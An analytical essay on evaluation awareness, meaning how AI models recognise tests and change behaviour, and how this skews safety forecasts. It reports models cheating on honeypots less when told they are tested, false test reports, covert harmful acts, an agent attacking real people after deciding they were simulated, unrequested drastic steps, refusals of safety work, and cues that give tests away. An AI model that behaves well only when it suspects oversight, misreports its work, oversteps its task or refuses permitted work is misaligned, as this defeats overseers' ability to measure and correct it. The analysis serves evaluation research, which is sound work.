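Suppose the old version of the coding agent makes 5 false test reports per 100,000 turns on easy tasks and 30 on hard ones. Users give it easy tasks 80% of the time, so its overall rate is 10. The new version is better at both, with rates of 3 and 18. If the company tests it with the old mix of tasks, it will forecast an overall rate of 6. But users soon notice the improvement and start giving the agent hard tasks half the time, which makes the real rate 10.5. The company forecast a drop and got a slight rise,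 even though the sandbox rates for easy and hard tasks were both accurate.

*Hierarchical World Models for Strategic AI Agents* makes the point formally, with a theorem that sets a lower limit on the gap between simulated and real outcomes for decisions that depend on human behaviour. The limit measures how much people change their behaviour once an AI system is in use. If users change a lot, the error will stay large even with a better copy of the company's servers.

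Such changes may be large, since new conversations seem to have been the main source of error in OpenAI's forecasts for GPT-5.2. But conversations also change for reasons unrelated to the model, such as the time of year, so this error isn't a precise measure of how people adapted.

One response is to release the agent to a few users first. Reid and colleagues recommend moving from simulation to a sandbox, then to a limited pilot, and then to full release with monitoring. A pilot includes real users' reactions, though a short one may end before users have changed their habits. Reid and colleagues add that people often supervise a pilot more closely than the final product, which can hide problems.

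The other response is to simulate the adaptation. A simulated user could start with easy tasks and hand over harder ones after each success. This added mechanism might be worth having because the old logs don't directly show the new mix of tasks. But it needs at least one new parameter, the speed at which users come to trust the agent, and guessing its value could make the forecast worse. The company could instead estimate it from how the share of hard tasks changed in the weeks after each of its earlier releases.

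## When the model recognises the test

An AI agent can notice that it is in a simulation and act differently. How much this distorts a forecast depends on how much more often the agent suspects a test in the simulation than in real use, and on how much that suspicion changes its behaviour.

Suppose the coding agent makes false test reports at a rate *p* when it suspects nothing and *q* when it suspects a test. It suspects a test in a share *a*_S of sandbox runs and a share *a*_R of real sessions. The sandbox then shows a rate of *a*_S*q* + (1 − *a*_S)*p*, the real rate is *a*_R*q* + (1 − *a*_R)*p*, and the difference is

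forecast − real rate = (*a*_S − *a*_R) × (*q* − *p*)

The error disappears if either bracket is zero. A developer can therefore try to make the sandbox look no more like a test than real use does, or try to train an agent that acts the same whether or not it believes it is being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) calls this consistency "evaluation invariance".

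### Recognising, remarking and reacting

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is, or may be, in a test. Researchers measure three different things under this name:

- **Recognition when asked.** Researchers show the model a transcript and ask whether it comes from a test. Souly and colleagues also put the question to a model at the end of a transcript loaded as its own conversation.
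- **Unprompted remarks.** A grader searches the model's reasoning and replies for any mention of a test.
- **Changed behaviour.** Researchers alter what the model believes, or how realistic the scenario is, and compare what it does.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* treats how often a model remarks unprompted that it is being tested as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can suspect a test without writing it down. How often a model says it is being tested when asked is probably closer to an upper bound, since the question may prompt a suspicion it would not otherwise have had.

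Neither measure shows whether suspecting a test changed the model's behaviour. Souly and colleagues found that models often mentioned that they might be in a test, continued the task, and later reasoned confidently as if the deployment were real.

The number of remarks graders find also depends on how much of the reasoning they can read. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which studies how models' own values bias their answers, graders found test awareness in 5.1% of cases when they read Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning and 2.6% when they read summaries. Souly and colleagues found none in GPT-5, but they had no access to its reasoning.

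### GPT-5.2 in tests and in real use

Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's behaviour in ordinary ChatGPT use, in conventional tests, and in deployment simulation, which replays real conversations. To measure whether the model could recognise a test, they had a separate copy of GPT-5.2 read each full transcript and classify it as a test or real use. Other graders searched the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone will grade or oversee the work.

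| Setting | Classified as a test | Says it is in an alignment test | Reasons about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real ChatGPT use | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Scheming tests | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Reward-hacking tests | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| MonorepoBench (coding) | 99.51% | 0% | 16.91% |
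| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |
| OpenAI-Proof QA (questions) | 98.89% | 0% | 0.84% |

Scheming tests check whether a model covertly pursues its own goals, and reward-hacking tests check whether it satisfies the scoring without doing the task. The copy of GPT-5.2 recognised every kind of conventional test at least 98.9% of the time, but the other two measures varied widely. The copy identified the mathematics problems as a test almost every time, but GPT-5.2 itself seldom thought about who would mark them while it was solving them.

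Exam-style questions, requests for a file called solution.py and other obvious features of the format gave most tests away. The real conversations that GPT-5.2 mistook for tests often came from users who were trying out the model or wanted help with school assignments. So the classifier was mostly recognising kinds of request rather than faults in a simulation. The company with the coding agent could copy its repository perfectly and still give the test away by asking for solution.py.

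Suppose, as before, that the agent makes 10 false reports per 100,000 turns when it doesn't suspect a test and 2 when it does. Suppose also that it suspects a test whenever GPT-5.2's classifier would. A conventional test would then forecast a rate of 2 per 100,000, while deployment simulation would forecast 9.6, which would match the real rate. The real rate would be only slightly below 10 because the agent would wrongly suspect a test in just over 5% of real sessions.

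That calculation assumes that a model acts on everything it could recognise when asked, which is too strong. But Williams and colleagues' graders judged that awareness of being tested affected the model's decisions more often in alignment tests than in deployment simulation.

### How often newer models suspect a test

Hobbhahn's talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025) put the rate of test awareness at 1 to 2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for later experimental models. The rise has not been steady. In Souly and colleagues' tests of research sabotage, Claude Sonnet 4.5 mentioned a possible test in 36.3% of cases when it could reason first, but a preview of the later Opus 4.5 did so in 17.1%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness to nearly the level of American ones within a few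 months.

The highest figure comes from the UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This figure measures how often the model raised the possibility of a test, not how often it believed this or changed its behaviour. To turn it into a forecast error, a developer would also need *a*_R, the rate of suspicion in comparable real work. Souly and colleagues point out that a sensitive task may arouse suspicion wherever it occurs. If Mythos 5.2 were just as suspicious of real requests of the same kind, the first bracket in the formula would be zero and the test would still be a fair guide to how it handles those requests, but most real requests are nothing like an alignment test.

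A common precaution is to discard runs in which the agent recognises the test, but a recognition rate of 96% also rules this out. *Self-Propagating Misalignment in LLM Agents* (2026) used language-model judges to check every simulated environment for giveaways, then discarded any run in which the agent's private notes showed that it knew it was being tested. Discarding such runs with Mythos 5.2 would leave about 4% of them.

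Discarding the runs in which the agent suspects a test can mislead even when suspicion is much rarer. Suppose 500 of 1,000 runs offer a chance to cheat, and an unsuspecting agent takes it 20% of the time. If the agent never suspected a test, it would cheat in 10% of all runs. Now suppose it suspects a test in 60% of the runs that offer a chance to cheat and in 10% of the others. Discarding those leaves 650 runs, of which 200 offer a chance to cheat and 40 involve cheating. The measured rate is then about 6%, because most of the discarded runs offered a chance to cheat.

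Researchers can also look inside the model for signs that it suspects a test. For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic used interpretability tools to read the model's internal states, and a judge scored each audit transcript from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means the readings connect awareness of the test to a concrete choice. According to cheema, 43% of Mythos 5.2 transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. This comes closer to measuring changed behaviour than counting the model's remarks does, but cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how large the changes were, or whether they made the model look better or worse.

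Counting how often a model remarks that it is being tested may also become less useful. The UK institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. In the technical report behind its findings, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues say that many of the properties that make agents easy to oversee are weakening, some faster than they had expected. A fall in the number of remarks could therefore mean that a test has become more convincing, or only that the model has written down less of its reasoning.

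### Telling a model that it is in a test

The simplest way to measure the second bracket, *q* − *p*, is to run the same task with and without a sentence saying that it is a test. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) did this with two Anthropic models on a honeypot, a task with a deliberate opportunity to cheat. The added sentence was "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour."

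With it, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs instead of 34%, while Fable 5.1 cheated in 53% instead of 57%. The same unrealistic honeypot would therefore have predicted Fable 5.1's behaviour reasonably well but Fable 5.2's poorly.

The true effect on Fable 5.2 may be larger than 27 points, since it may already have suspected a test in some runs without the sentence. If it suspected one in half of those runs, its rate in the other half would be about 61%, close to Fable 5.1's. This has some support in peralice's other results, where Fable 5.2 cheated in almost none of the runs on most honeypots but did cheat on an ordinary benchmark task that happened to have exploitable flaws. These results are tentative, as peralice says, because they come from only a couple of days' work. The sentence was also the most telling change from an earlier set of experiments, so a different wording might have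 had less effect.

*Value Leakage* had a similar result with a different behaviour. When a note said that the prompt was part of an evaluation of their behaviour, the models mentioned testing more often and gave much less biased answers. The paper argues that the models can't have silently assumed they were being tested all along, because they would then have learned nothing new from the note. This inference is sensible and suggests that the original measurements of bias were not badly distorted, although the note might also have turned a vague suspicion into certainty.

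OpenAI's results look different at first. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks, both in tests and in similar situations in real use. All six did worse in the tests, though one would expect models on their best behaviour to do better.

Telling the agents that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference, but telling them an objective for the evaluation changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether that objective was right or wrong. The gaps between tests and real use were also largest for the models that most often stated a wrong objective in their reasoning.

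The coding agent might find a note in the repository with a request that nobody change the payment module. It may work around the note if it thinks the test is about persistence, but it will probably stop and ask if it thinks the test is about following restrictions. An agent that knows only that it's in a test has to guess which, and if it guesses right in some runs and wrong in others, the effects can cancel in the average. So Hsu and Arnesen's null result does not show that awareness had no effect on individual runs.

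This may also reconcile the three experiments. The sentences in peralice's test and *Value Leakage* both changed the results, and both hinted at the objective by mentioning the agent's or model's behaviour.

### Changing belief from the inside

Anthropic's researchers have altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's belief that it is being tested without adding any words to the prompt. They steered the model, which means weakening or strengthening particular internal features while it runs. Hobbhahn says that when they weakened features related to fake or suspicious content, the model talked less about being in a test and misbehaved more. Hobbhahn also reports that removing awareness of being tested increased covert harmful behaviour and that adding it reduced such behaviour.

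This is direct evidence that recognition can make a model look safer than it is. The size of the effect is harder to interpret, because a feature for suspicious content may help the model detect more than tests. A model that is worse at noticing a fake company may also be worse at noticing a fraudulent request, and could misbehave more for that reason.

A model can also behave worse when it believes it is in a simulation. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an attack on real people who had nothing to do with the task. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulation. The model often concluded that its targets were simulated and gave invalid justifications for this.

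It also often attacked in situations where it answered, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. So the belief can't fully explain the attacks. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat bad behaviour as important evidence of a failure even when the model reasons that nothing is real. Their case also shows that *a*_R is not always small, since a model can mistake the real world for a test.

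### Making the same test more realistic

In an automated audit, one model, the auditor, invents a scenario and writes the user messages and tool outputs that the tested model sees. Auditing tools now score this material for realism as they produce it. Petri 2.0, a version of Anthropic's tool, has a filter that rates each of the auditor's actions and asks for a revision if the rating is too low. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* goes further with a method called critique refinement:

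1. The auditor drafts its next message or tool output.
2. A copy of the tested model explains what would make the draft look more like real use.
3. The auditor rewrites it, and the copy chooses the more lifelike version.
4. The auditor repeats this for several drafts, and the copy picks a winner from among them.

The researchers then showed the tested model an audit and a real transcript and asked it to rank them by realism. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the model ranks the audit higher. Guessing would again give 50%.

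| Tested model | Win rate, ordinary audit | Win rate, critique refinement | Concerning behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% | rose |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% | rose |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% | rose |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% | fell |

Remarks about testing also became less common, though GPT-5.5 had made very few to begin with.

The refined audits also contained different situations, which were longer, more gradual and less blunt. The results therefore don't establish that the first three models had behaved well earlier because they recognised the test. In ordinary audits, the harmful request was usually obvious and Sonnet 4.6 refused it. In the refined ones, the harm was part of routine work and the model went along with it, often after its own reasoning had identified the problem.

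GPT-5.5's score fell for a similar reason. Much of its concerning behaviour had been drastic steps nobody requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the refined audits no longer created the situations that triggered them. So a change in measured behaviour after an audit becomes more realistic isn't enough to show that recognising the test had been distorting the results.

DISH, the other technique in the same paper, changes the content less. It keeps the scenario instructions but runs the tested model inside real coding software such as Claude Code. Sonnet 4.6's win rate rose from 9% to 21%, and GPT-5.5's from 0.1% to 3%, but unprompted awareness stayed about the same for every model. The concerning-behaviour score, which runs from 0 to 1, rose slightly for most models and fell slightly for Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the largest increase, from 0.31 to 0.41.

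The scenarios are probably why awareness did not fall. Most involved high-stakes events, such as a chance for the model to copy itself to another computer, which are just as unusual when the software is real. Adding critique refinement, which softens the scenario itself, to DISH lowered Opus 4.7's awareness score from 0.31 to 0.01. Models also recognised Souly and colleagues' sabotage tests because the tasks were unusual.

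One result runs counter to Hobbhahn's. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* reports that Lindner and colleagues found that measured sabotage by Gemini agents fell almost to zero when the environments were more realistic and contained fewer nudges to misbehave. Because both changed, realism may have contributed little to the drop. In *ANCHOR*, a realistic working context moved the harm and risk scores in opposite directions. To keep hints out of the files, the auditor extracted only harmless facts about the person's job, and a separate model then wrote the files from those facts.

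How researchers score realism also matters. In *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026), people rated the test scenarios 4.10 out of 5 for realism, but a scenario can convince people and still contain a pattern that a model recognises. If a judge compares test transcripts with real ones that all show good behaviour, it may also treat misbehaviour itself as the sign of a test. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) avoids this by including 10 sessions with misbehaviour among its 30 real ones. It also compares each simulated continuation with the real session it continues, which shows whether the audit made that session less realistic.

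### Which behaviours recognition distorts

This evidence suggests that recognising a test distorts the results for some behaviours, so tests of those behaviours must be realistic. For other behaviours, models often recognise the test and act as they would have anyway, so a developer could spend the effort of making the test realistic on something else.

The first applies to behaviour that a model can suppress once it guesses what the examiner wants. Cheating by Fable 5.2, value-driven bias and covert harmful actions all became less common when models believed, or had more reason to believe, that they were being tested. It also applies to decisions about warnings and restrictions, although there the distortion made agents look worse. For these behaviours, a low rate in an obvious test is weak evidence of how often they occur in real use.

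The second reading fits behaviour that the model has no reason to change. A model that recognises a mathematics exam presumably tries to solve the problems, as it would for a user. Refusals may also carry over. In Souly and colleagues' tests, Sonnet 4.5 often refused to help with safety research, and it twice refused to help the researchers with their actual work. Those are only two anecdotes, but nobody had staged them. The second reading also fits Fable 5.1's cheating, so the right reading can change from one version of a model to the next.

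Test recognition may distort models' rankings less than their rates. Petri's invented scenarios and Sheahan and Carroll's replayed public chats ranked models almost identically, which would be less likely if recognition had made some models look much better than they are and others only slightly better. But recognition could have lowered every model's rate by the same factor without changing the ranking.

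False test reports could belong to either group. An agent that carelessly assumes its tests passed will probably do so in a sandbox too, while one that knowingly hides a failure may be more honest when it suspects it is being tested. The company could run the same tasks three ways: unchanged, with a sentence saying that they are a test, and with a sentence saying that the test measures honest reporting. If false reports dropped sharply in the third version, the company would have a reason to distrust the forecast.

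Finding no drop would be reassuring only if the agent didn't already suspect a test. Suppose it suspects one in 96% of the unchanged runs, and its rates are again 10 when it doesn't suspect a test and 2 when it does. The unchanged sandbox would show a rate of 2.3 and the labelled one 2.0, a difference too small to notice, even though suspicion cuts the rate by four-fifths. To detect the effect, the company would have to compare the sandbox with real sessions in which the agent had no reason to suspect a test.
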